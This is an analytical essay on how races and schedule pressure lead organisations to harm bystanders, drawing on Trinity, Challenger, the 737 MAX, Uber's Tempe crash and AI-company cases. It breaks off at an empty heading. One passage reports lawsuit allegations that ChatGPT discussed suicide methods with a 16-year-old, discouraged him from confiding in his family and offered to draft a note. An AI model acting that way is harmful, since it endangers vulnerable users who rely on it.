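The bomb exploded at about 5:30 a.m. on top of a 100-foot tower, with the force of about 21,000 tons of TNT. Because the explosion was so close to the ground, the fireball drew up large amounts of soil. Monitors expected the cloud to drift north-west, but most of the fallout went north-east.

At 8:30, a team in a gorge about 20 miles from the explosion measured roughly 20 roentgens an hour. Warren had said before the test that he would begin to worry at 10, and two days before it, he and Louis Hempelmann, the head of the Los Alamos medical group, had set 15 as the upper safe limit. The monitors believed that nobody lived in the gorge, which they named Hot Canyon. Twenty minutes later, they measured 6.5 east of Bingham and noted that exposure there was nearing the evacuation limit. The chief monitor sent a courier to report that it might reach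 90% of that limit.

The readings then fell, and at one o'clock the army dismissed the soldiers waiting to evacuate residents. That afternoon, a counter in the town of Carrizozo went off the scale. Officials considered moving the townspeople but decided to wait, and the radiation there proved low. Radios had failed or gone out of range during the day, so headquarters was telling Washington that the danger was decreasing while monitors farther out were still finding fallout.

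The next day, Hempelmann and a colleague returned to Hot Canyon and found an adobe house, hidden from the road, where an elderly couple named Ratliff lived with their grandson. The army's map omitted the house and another family nearby. Mr Ratliff later said the ground had looked as if it were covered with light snow. The family drank rainwater that ran off their roof, and it rained on the night after the test. The doctors decided the radiation was no longer high enough to justify a hasty evacuation.

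The table compares the limits with the project's own estimates of exposure.

| Limit or estimate | Roentgens |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos worker, per day | 0.1 |
| Staff at the test, single exposure | 5 |
| Residents, total that would lead to evacuation | 60–100 |
| Residents, upper limit over two weeks, set on 14 July | 75 |
| Ratliff house, estimated over two weeks | 47 |
| Outdoors in Hot Canyon, estimated over two weeks | 100 |

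The Ratliffs' estimated exposure was 33 times what the project considered tolerable over two weeks of ordinary work, but below the level at which it planned to evacuate people. Leaving them there therefore followed the project's evacuation rule. But the rule was very permissive, and the estimate left out any radioactive material they had breathed in, eaten or drunk.

Five days after the test, Warren reported to Groves that the dust had been "potentially a very serious hazard" over a band nearly 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended holding future tests at least 150 miles from any population. In a private letter to Nolan the next day, he called the result a narrow escape and wrote that many people would have died if a steady wind had laid the dust down as planned.

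Doctors and army agents visited the Ratliffs at least seven times over the next two years, using pretexts to check whether they looked ill. They never told the family why they had come, even after the government announced that Trinity was an atomic test. Hempelmann admitted decades later that a few people had probably received too much radiation, but that neither side could prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it."

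### Later findings and compensation

The final version of the CDC study, published in 2010, found that exposure rates in public areas had reached 10,000 times what is now allowed. It did not estimate how many people became ill, because nobody had measured how much radioactive material residents took in through air, food and water.

Researchers at the National Cancer Institute later reconstructed the radiation doses from the Trinity fallout. They estimated that the fallout could account for 9.7% of thyroid cancers among people living in New Mexico in 1945, but only 0.3% of all cancers in that group. The thyroid is especially vulnerable because it collects radioactive iodine. Five counties accounted for more than 70% of the projected extra cancers.

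Tucker and Alvarez suspect that the test also killed infants. New Mexico's infant death rate was 89.1 per 1,000 births in 1944, rose to 100.8 in 1945 and fell to 78.2 in 1946, with a peak in the months after the test. They found no unusual heat, rain or flooding that could explain the rise. But a disease outbreak could also cause a short peak, and county-wide figures cannot show whether the infants who died had been exposed to more fallout than those who lived.

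In 1990, Congress created a compensation programme for people who had lived downwind of the later nuclear tests in Nevada. It excluded those downwind of Trinity, although 28 of New Mexico's 33 counties had received more fallout than some of the counties it covered. A law passed in July 2025 added New Mexico. People who lived in the state for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962 and later developed one of the listed cancers can claim $100,000 from the Justice Department until the end of 2027. They do not have to prove that fallout caused their illness, which would usually be impossible. The law does not cover infant deaths of the kind that Tucker and Alvarez describe.

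### Did the race cause the harm?

Germany had already lost the war by July 1945, so beating it cannot have been a reason not to warn people living near the Trinity test. The race may still have contributed indirectly, because fear of a German bomb had given the project its money, secrecy and habit of putting speed first, all of which remained after the fear had gone. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who later ran one of the project's laboratories, remembered that "all else, including safety, was secondary."

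Secrecy explains the lack of a warning more directly. Groves did not want Japan to learn about the bomb, and strangers asking ranchers to leave their homes would have caused talk. But secrecy did not rule out every precaution. Officials already had a cover story about gas shells, and they could have used it to tell people to stay indoors and avoid drinking from their cisterns, without delaying the test by even an hour. According to the CDC study, the story also offered a fairly inconspicuous way to evacuate selected residents.

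The doctors' visits to the Ratliffs help to distinguish military secrecy from fear of lawsuits as motives for hiding the danger. By the autumn of 1945, the war was over and the test was public knowledge, so military secrecy gave the doctors much less reason to keep the danger from the family, but the risk of a legal claim remained. Before the test, that risk had helped residents because it led Groves to pay for monitors and an evacuation force. Afterwards, it gave officials a reason to keep quiet, because people who don't know they have been exposed cannot sue.

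Potsdam and the war with Japan better explain the choice of date. Both gave the project reason to hurry even though no competitor was close to building a bomb. Potsdam set a deadline, although Groves's remark to Rotblat suggests that rivalry with the Soviet Union was already part of the reason for that deadline. Ignorance also helps explain why the doctors set the evacuation limit so high, since they were thinking mainly about radiation sickness, not about cancers decades later. But it does not explain why they failed to tell the Ratliffs about a danger that worried them enough to keep checking on the family.

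The planners knew that people lived near the test site. Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist in charge of the test, wrote a memorandum that went through the nearby ranches and towns one by one to prepare for possible harm. This fits an excuse better than ethical fading, because the planners saw the danger and judged it acceptable. But Bainbridge called the matter the "medical legal" problem, and Groves seems to have seen it similarly. In the inequality G > C + w × H, lawsuits and publicity belong to C, the project's private risk. The planners may have paid close attention to C while giving little thought to H, the harm itself, and so noticed the residents mainly as people who might sue.

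The Nevada tests began in 1951, two years after the first Soviet nuclear test, so the United States now had a real competitor. Officials also knew far more about fallout than they had at Trinity, yet they chose a site about 65 miles from Las Vegas, less than half the distance Warren had recommended. The government later apologised to people living downwind for putting them in danger through deception. Compared with Trinity, the danger to local people is therefore harder to explain by ignorance and easier to explain by competition. But both countries already had the bomb, and neither could win most of the prize by finishing a particular test first, so the Nevada tests are better evidence about an arms competition than about a race.

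## How organisations turn a race into schedule pressure

Leaders who fear a rival often respond by setting a launch date and a budget. They seldom tell engineers to take more risks. Engineers who work to that date and budget may never think about the rival, so they can endanger people nearby without feeling any rivalry or believing that the harm is necessary. At the Trinity nuclear test, for example, Groves had already turned the Potsdam conference into a deadline, so the meteorologist did not need to think about Stalin to accept a stormy date.

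### How pressure affects information about harm

Suppose the head of the rocket company expects a competitor to fire its engine in two weeks, so schedules the company's own test for day 13 and tells the engineers only the date. If early tasks overrun, the engineers have less time for whatever they left until last. That is often safety checks, because many of them need a finished engine. The company may then never work out how far debris could fly, which would leave the managers with no estimate of the danger to the town on day 13, even though nobody decided to ignore it.

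A tight budget can prevent the company from ever collecting the information. A manager who must save money could cut spending on either the fuel system or the study of where debris would land. Everyone will notice an inadequate fuel system because the engine won't start, but a missing debris study has no visible effect until someone gets hurt.

Bonuses give individuals a reason not to look for problems. An engineer who will earn $20,000 if the test happens on day 13 loses the money by finding a serious fault on day 12. In the inequality G > C + w × H, the bonus raises the engineer's own G, even if a short delay would hardly affect the company's chance of winning. The bonus can also lower the engineer's estimate of H, because someone who runs fewer checks finds fewer dangers.

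The burden of proof decides what happens when nobody is sure whether a test is safe. Engineers normally have to show that it is safe, but managers in a hurry may ask anyone who wants a delay to show that it is unsafe. Suppose the company requires 95% certainty either way, and the engineers think the test has a 20% chance of injuring residents. If they must prove it safe, the test can't go ahead, because they are only 80% sure. If they must prove it dangerous, the test goes ahead, and it would even with a 90% chance of injury. Reversing the burden also gives managers a reason to cancel safety studies. When engineers have to prove a test safe, cancelling a debris study delays the test, but when they have to prove it dangerous, cancelling the study removes evidence that could have stopped it.

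Splitting responsibility between departments can hide a danger from all of them. One team may know that the engine sometimes throws off metal, and another that a school has opened nearby, while neither knows enough to worry. Warnings also get lost on their way up. If four managers in a chain each pass on a warning 80% of the time, it reaches the top 41% of the time. If schedule pressure lowers each manager's rate to 60%, it reaches the top only 13% of the time.

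An engineer who reports a fault may lose a promotion or a job, while most of the benefit goes to residents who will never hear about the report. An engineer who assumes that a colleague has already reported the fault will also think a second report is unlikely to change anything. If nobody speaks up, leaders may mistake the silence for good news and set an earlier date for the next test.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

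The loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 shows that schedule pressure can arise without a race. Congress had underfunded the shuttle, so NASA depended on the fees companies paid to have satellites launched, and more flights meant more income. Europe's Ariane rocket competed for the same customers, but neither side could win most of the market by launching on a particular day.

Morton Thiokol built the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, using rubber seals called O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but the company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. It was 36°F (2°C) at lift-off, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

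The burden of proof had reversed during a telephone conference the night before the Challenger launch. Thiokol's head of engineering later told the presidential commission that the company had found itself trying to prove to NASA that the booster would not work. A more senior manager had told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, which was close to a direct instruction to change how he framed the decision.

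The engineers could not prove danger with the data they had, partly because of how they had analysed it. They looked for a link between temperature and seal damage only among flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission later added the flights without seal damage. Heat had damaged seals on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 0.3% chance that the seven flights with damaged seals would include the four coldest.

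NASA had known about the booster damage for years and kept flying. In 1996 the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed this to the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safe practice because earlier departures ended without disaster. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes how engineers at first treated damage to a returned booster as an increased risk. They then identified a cause peculiar to that flight, fixed it, ran tests and classified the remaining risk as acceptable. Most later flights came back undamaged, which seemed to prove them right. When damage appeared again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, although they had originally expected none.

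A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The shuttle had completed 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. If a fault destroyed one flight in 25 on average, there would still be a 38% chance of completing 24 flights without losing a shuttle.

Vaughan names three causes that worked together: the booster team's shared belief that the risk was acceptable, a wider culture of production, and "structural secrecy", where the way an organisation is divided keeps people from seeing the whole danger. Schedule pressure was mainly part of the culture of production, and it mattered more as something everyone had come to regard as normal work than as an order to launch.

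Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* contradicts the usual account, in which managers knowingly broke rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan had also expected to find misconduct, but found from NASA's documents that the actions the commission had called violations followed NASA's rules. Vaughan therefore concludes that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct, but agrees that production pressure played a critical role.

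Allinson's *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* criticises this account for portraying administrators as blindly carrying on with business as usual. In the telephone conference, the engineers gave an explicit warning and particular managers chose to overrule it, which supports the objection. Following the rules doesn't show that those managers chose well. However, knowingly risking a disaster would have been a poor gamble even for managers who cared only about the schedule, since the disaster grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years. It is more likely that they thought a disaster very improbable. Normalisation would then have lowered their estimates of C and H without changing how much they cared about the astronauts.

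NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank struck a wing. Foam had broken off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept it. Managers had a screensaver that counted down to a deadline for building the space station. The investigators reached conclusions much like Vaughan's, but Vaughan wrote a chapter of their report, so it is not independent support.

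### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, an airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees a month later that Boeing would probably design a new plane instead of putting new engines on its 737. The head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeings for more than a decade, then called Boeing to warn that the airline was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By August 2011, Boeing had announced the MAX, a 737 with new engines. One analyst put its cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

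The competition between Airbus and Boeing, two long-standing rivals, was not quite a race, because finishing first did not bring most of the prize. American Airlines split its order, taking 260 planes from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. The contest for each large order was closer to a race.

The MAX's larger engines sat higher and further forward, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, false readings from this sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane more than 20 times before it crashed off Indonesia. False readings also led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines plane on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all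 346 people on board.

Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, and Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to it. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011, it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million a plane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. According to the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Staff agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

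The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found evidence of most of the pressures described above in Boeing's 737 MAX programme. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the programme's head called it an "excitement generator". In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing of the plane's electronics to save money. It also rewarded the chief project engineer with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

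That engineer approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016 without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He also didn't know about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. The test result appeared in at least six versions of an internal document, and at least four Boeing employees whose job was to check the plane on the FAA's behalf knew of it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 survey of employees with that job, 39% of those who answered said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

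Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing updated an old plane and hurried to finish it, but it does not show that Boeing had to economise on safety. Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have afforded more testing. Many current and former employees traced the emphasis on profit to Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, long before Airbus launched the A320neo. But the promise to Southwest was both a way to compete and a reason to cut costs, so the two motives can't be fully separated.

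Weak regulation better explains how the danger got through certification than why Boeing created it. The FAA left much of the checking to Boeing employees, and the FAA's draft review after the first crash found no breach of the rules. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote its report. They had political reasons to criticise a regulator under a Republican president, but they based much of the report on Boeing's own records.

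Airbus was competing for the same airlines and also put new engines on an existing plane. Its A320 family has three sensors of the kind that failed on the MAX, and its computers can normally reject one that disagrees with the other two. But Airbus had chosen three sensors in the 1980s and was ahead in this contest, so this can't show what it would have done in Boeing's position. According to the US Air Force, the version of MCAS on Boeing's own KC-46 military tanker compared readings from two sensors, so Boeing knew how to make the system less dependent on a single part.

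### Uber's automated test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicyclist and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it never predicted her path correctly.

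With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent braking. It was also programmed not to brake hard if that would only make the crash less severe rather than prevent it. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking as well, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. When researchers later recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either stopped in time or slowed significantly before hitting it.

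Uber was therefore relying on the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's poor oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then introduced a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more cars. It also left nobody else in the car to notice if the operator was using a phone. Supervisors rarely checked the video from the operator-facing cameras, although such checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year.

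Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. Uber trained its operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, and they routinely saw people do so, but its software could not anticipate this.

The NTSB's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, thought Uber had removed the second person because the tests seemed to be going well. That would resemble the normalisation of deviance. The operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times.

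The NTSB did not mention a competitor or a deadline in any of its 19 findings, so the evidence of pressure to catch up comes mainly from journalists. In 2016, Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, told Business Insider that the company would not survive if a competitor launched a cheaper driverless taxi service first. Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to meet its target in Arizona of 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, averaged about 5,600 miles in California, but the two figures are hard to compare because the roads and counting methods differed. Uber also hoped to launch a driverless service by the end of the year, and local managers wanted to give the new chief executive a smooth ride that April.

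Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck project, emailed executives to warn that the test cars were hitting things about every 15,000 miles. The Information published the warning nine months later.

Pressure to catch up is a plausible reason for moving to one operator, because the change lets a company run more cars and collect data faster. But it also makes each mile cheaper, so a company that only wanted to save money might have done the same. The link between this pressure and the disabled braking is weaker, since Uber gave a technical reason for disabling it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar's frequency so that both systems could work together by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. This suggests that more time or a higher priority could have solved the original problem.

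Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test. Uber sent cars there in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because Uber had refused to apply for a permit. But Waymo tested in Arizona under the same rules, so weak regulation cannot explain any difference between the two companies. In 2013, Google had let employees try a car that drove itself on motorways, and found some of them napping or using their phones. It then gave up on selling a car that relied on its driver to take over. Waymo still used human operators in tests, but this shows that a competitor of Uber had taken the danger of inattention seriously years earlier. Waymo was also ahead and had a much richer parent company, so it had less to lose by being cautious.

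### What counteracts the pressure

In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Pierson told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that when they met five weeks later, he said the military would have halted production over problems like the factory's. The programme head allegedly replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production, and the first MAX crashed three months after the meeting. Pierson had no power to halt production himself, though a halt might not have prevented the crashes, which resulted mainly from the plane's design.

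If someone whose pay and promotion did not depend on the schedule had the authority to stop work, one refusal would be enough to prevent the harm. Independence is essential. Thiokol and Boeing both had people whose formal role was to raise objections, but Thiokol's managers depended on NASA for business, and the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were paid by Boeing. The person with the authority must also be kept informed. FAA officials approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had just made it more powerful.

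After the Tempe crash, Uber set up a separate safety department, put two people back in each car and installed cameras that alert supervisors when an operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB judged that these changes only began to address the problems.

Protected reporting gives staff another way to warn someone who can act. In the example of the four managers, the warning reached the top 13% of the time. A separate channel that worked 60% of the time would raise this to 65% if the two channels failed independently. American aviation has had such a channel since 1976. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collects their confidential reports, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

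Congress extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers in 2020, but an expert review it had ordered found in February 2024 that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts.

Liability raises C, the developer's private risk, but it deters people only if they think harm is likely enough. The two MAX crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by early 2020, including losses from grounding the fleet. If managers had foreseen a loss of that size, saving $400 million by avoiding simulator training would have made financial sense only if it added less than about 2 percentage points to the chance of that loss. They probably thought the added chance was far smaller. Normalisation of deviance therefore weakens the deterrent effect of liability, because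 people don't expect to pay for an accident that they have come to regard as very unlikely.

Liability also has to reach the people who set the dates and budgets. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over Herzberg's death, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vaughan considers punishing individuals appropriate but not enough, because their replacements will work under the same conditions.

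## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

Boeing set a tight schedule in response to Airbus's new plane, and AI companies can likewise base their deadlines on a rival's launch date. Much of the evidence about harm to users and neighbours comes from lawsuits in which no judge or jury has yet decided whether the company is liable.

### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model it used to run ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google presented new versions of its Gemini models. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, written on behalf of the parents of a user who died, alleges that OpenAI had planned to release the model later that year. According to the complaint, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch forward after learning Google's date, which cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. The complaint also alleges that Altman personally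 overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Some staff accounts support the claim of haste. One employee said colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The team that checks OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks later described the testing as "squeezed". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of safety work that was "rushed and not very solid" because of shipping dates.

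OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* gives a different account of the testing, reporting that more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before the launch. An OpenAI spokesperson also told The Washington Post in 2024 that the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for staff. The two accounts of the testing could both be true if outsiders tested early versions for months and the company's own final checks took a week.

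It is less clear that the haste put users in danger. The team that felt rushed was testing mainly for dangers such as help with biological weapons, not for harm to users in distress. The lawyers point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, but that test seems to have consisted of single questions. When OpenAI later tested the model on longer conversations, it scored 73.5%. The later test may also have used harder questions, but if the length of the conversations explains the drop, months of single-question testing would not have revealed the problem, though more time might have let staff design a better test.

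### Deaths of chatbot users

The user in that case, Adam Raine, was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt and offered to draft a suicide note.

The parents' lawyers also blame changes to OpenAI's rules, which they argue the company made to keep users talking and so dominate the market. From 2022, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. Five days before the GPT-4o launch, it published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. In it, OpenAI told ChatGPT to give people in distress space to feel heard, to offer crisis resources and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care.

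A flat refusal could leave a suicidal person feeling rejected, so there is a reasonable case for replacing it. The new rules still told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. The old rule also covered less than the lawyers suggest, since a person can mention suicidal thoughts without asking for content that promotes suicide. However, ChatGPT already blocked requests for copyrighted song lyrics, so OpenAI could probably have made it stop the most dangerous conversations too.

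The February 2025 change came nine months after Google's event, so a rush to beat that event cannot explain it. If competition contributed, it was probably the continuing contest for users' attention, which is more like the New York garages' competition for regular customers than a race.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In its answer to the suit in November 2025, it denied causing the death, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Lawyers for other users repeated the claim about one week of testing in two lawsuits in June 2026, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). These suits add alleged victims but little new evidence about the testing, because they rely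 on many of the same staff remarks.

On the day Adam died, Altman defended OpenAI's approach to safety at a conference. He said the company learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". The stakes are low only for society as a whole. An early user who gets dangerous advice can lose as much as they would in any later catastrophe, though early release may be a sensible way to avoid one.

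A Florida mother had similarly sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

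Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, so it was not hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT. Its founders had left Google after the company declined to release a chatbot they had built there. One of them, Noam Shazeer, later said that large companies thought launching anything fun was too risky for their brands. A cautious company may therefore lose its least cautious developers to start-ups, which would make a new industry more reckless even if competition changed nobody's values.

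### Gas turbines near Memphis

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when its main competitors already had successful models. The company advertises that it built Colossus, its first large data centre in Memphis, in 122 days. It brought in gas turbines for electricity. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 on the site before the county health department issued a permit for 15 in July 2025.

xAI put turbines for its second data centre, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. According to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the NAACP alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed turbines there without permits between August and December 2025, and had at least 27 by April. It estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form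 smog. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives much higher alleged figures of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The estimates may cover different numbers of turbines, and neither measures residents' actual exposure.

Some residents have also brought a proposed class action over noise from the power plant. xAI and SpaceX reply that several of the claims rest on flawed legal theories, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. Noise is a clearer local harm than smog, because residents can hear where it comes from, while smog spreads over a region and mixes with traffic pollution.

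xAI's defence against the NAACP is that Mississippi's environmental regulator told it in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permits. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under the relevant rules and that the regulator's view did not bind the court. She let the case continue but did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

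The regulator's advice makes it harder to conclude that xAI knowingly ignored the law. It is less relevant to whether the company cared about its neighbours, since xAI could have fitted more pollution controls even if nobody required them.

The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court treated each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, about $1.25 billion a month for computing, or roughly $41 million a day. That money is revenue rather than profit and may pay for computing at other sites. Even so, a company that expected to earn anything close to that amount could find it worthwhile to start early and pay the fines. In the two-company example, *k*, the share of the harm that the company pays for, would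 then be too low to make it wait.

The payments also make it harder to tell how large a role the race plays, because a company that rents out computing power has a reason to run its data centres at full capacity even if it has given up on building the best AI itself.

### Federal policy on data centres

The US government has treated building data centres quickly as part of an effort to beat China. Its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, recommended reducing regulations under the Clean Air Act and other environmental laws to speed up permits. On the same day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether he would support slowing AI down, he pointed to China and added that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

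The government has also sided with xAI in Mississippi, where the Justice Department asked the court in June 2026 to dismiss the NAACP's suit (Moon, 2026, *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*). Judge Brown let the department join the case but ruled that it could not end the suit by itself (The Dispute Index, 2026, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*). The department then sought a declaration that it does have that power (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). If it succeeds, residents elsewhere may find it harder to hold a company accountable for pollution when the government wants that company to build quickly.

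xAI has told an appeals court that the US military relies on Grok, its AI model, for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). This may be a good reason to keep Grok running. It would justify the pollution only if no cleaner way of running Grok would do. The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls, so xAI would need to show that fitting them would interrupt the military's work, or that the military could not use computing from another site in the meantime.

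### Safety promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have also accounted for competitors in their safety policies. In 2023, Anthropic published its first policy for scaling up its models and promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It revised the policy in February 2026. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the new version commits Anthropic to delaying dangerous AI as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

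Anthropic's reason was that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This necessity belief could be correct, but the new condition makes the promise weakest in a close race, which is when models of AI races predict that a leader has the strongest incentive to cut safety. A company one month ahead might decide that its lead is not significant and continue development.

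The old promise had a weakness too, because it gave rivals little reason to slow down if they expected Anthropic to break it once it became hard to keep. A company might actually keep a more modest promise. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the situation and told Axios that they could have avoided it by pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

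OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which sets the safeguards a model needs before release, allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

This is a careful version of the replacement argument. If a rival's model already helps anyone make a particular weapon, a second model that does so may add little danger. But one careless release could lead several companies with such clauses to relax their safeguards, much as one person's choice was enough to kill all the mice in the experiment with groups of eight. The clause's final condition is meant to prevent this, but the company itself judges whether that condition is met.

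As with other local harms, the replacement argument does not excuse most harm to a company's own users, but these catastrophic-risk policies mostly leave such harm out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines a systemic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A hundred separate suicides would not meet that definition, because they would not be one incident. Companies handle harm to individual users under other rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but a company could keep every promise in its catastrophic-risk policy and still release a chatbot that is dangerous for some of its users.

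Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is a rare test of whether a refusal changes anything. The company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department stopped using them. The military found a replacement within hours, when OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. It is disputed whether the military got everything Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics think its agreement leaves wide room for military use. Anthropic also benefited from refusing, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days.

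### When OpenAI slowed down

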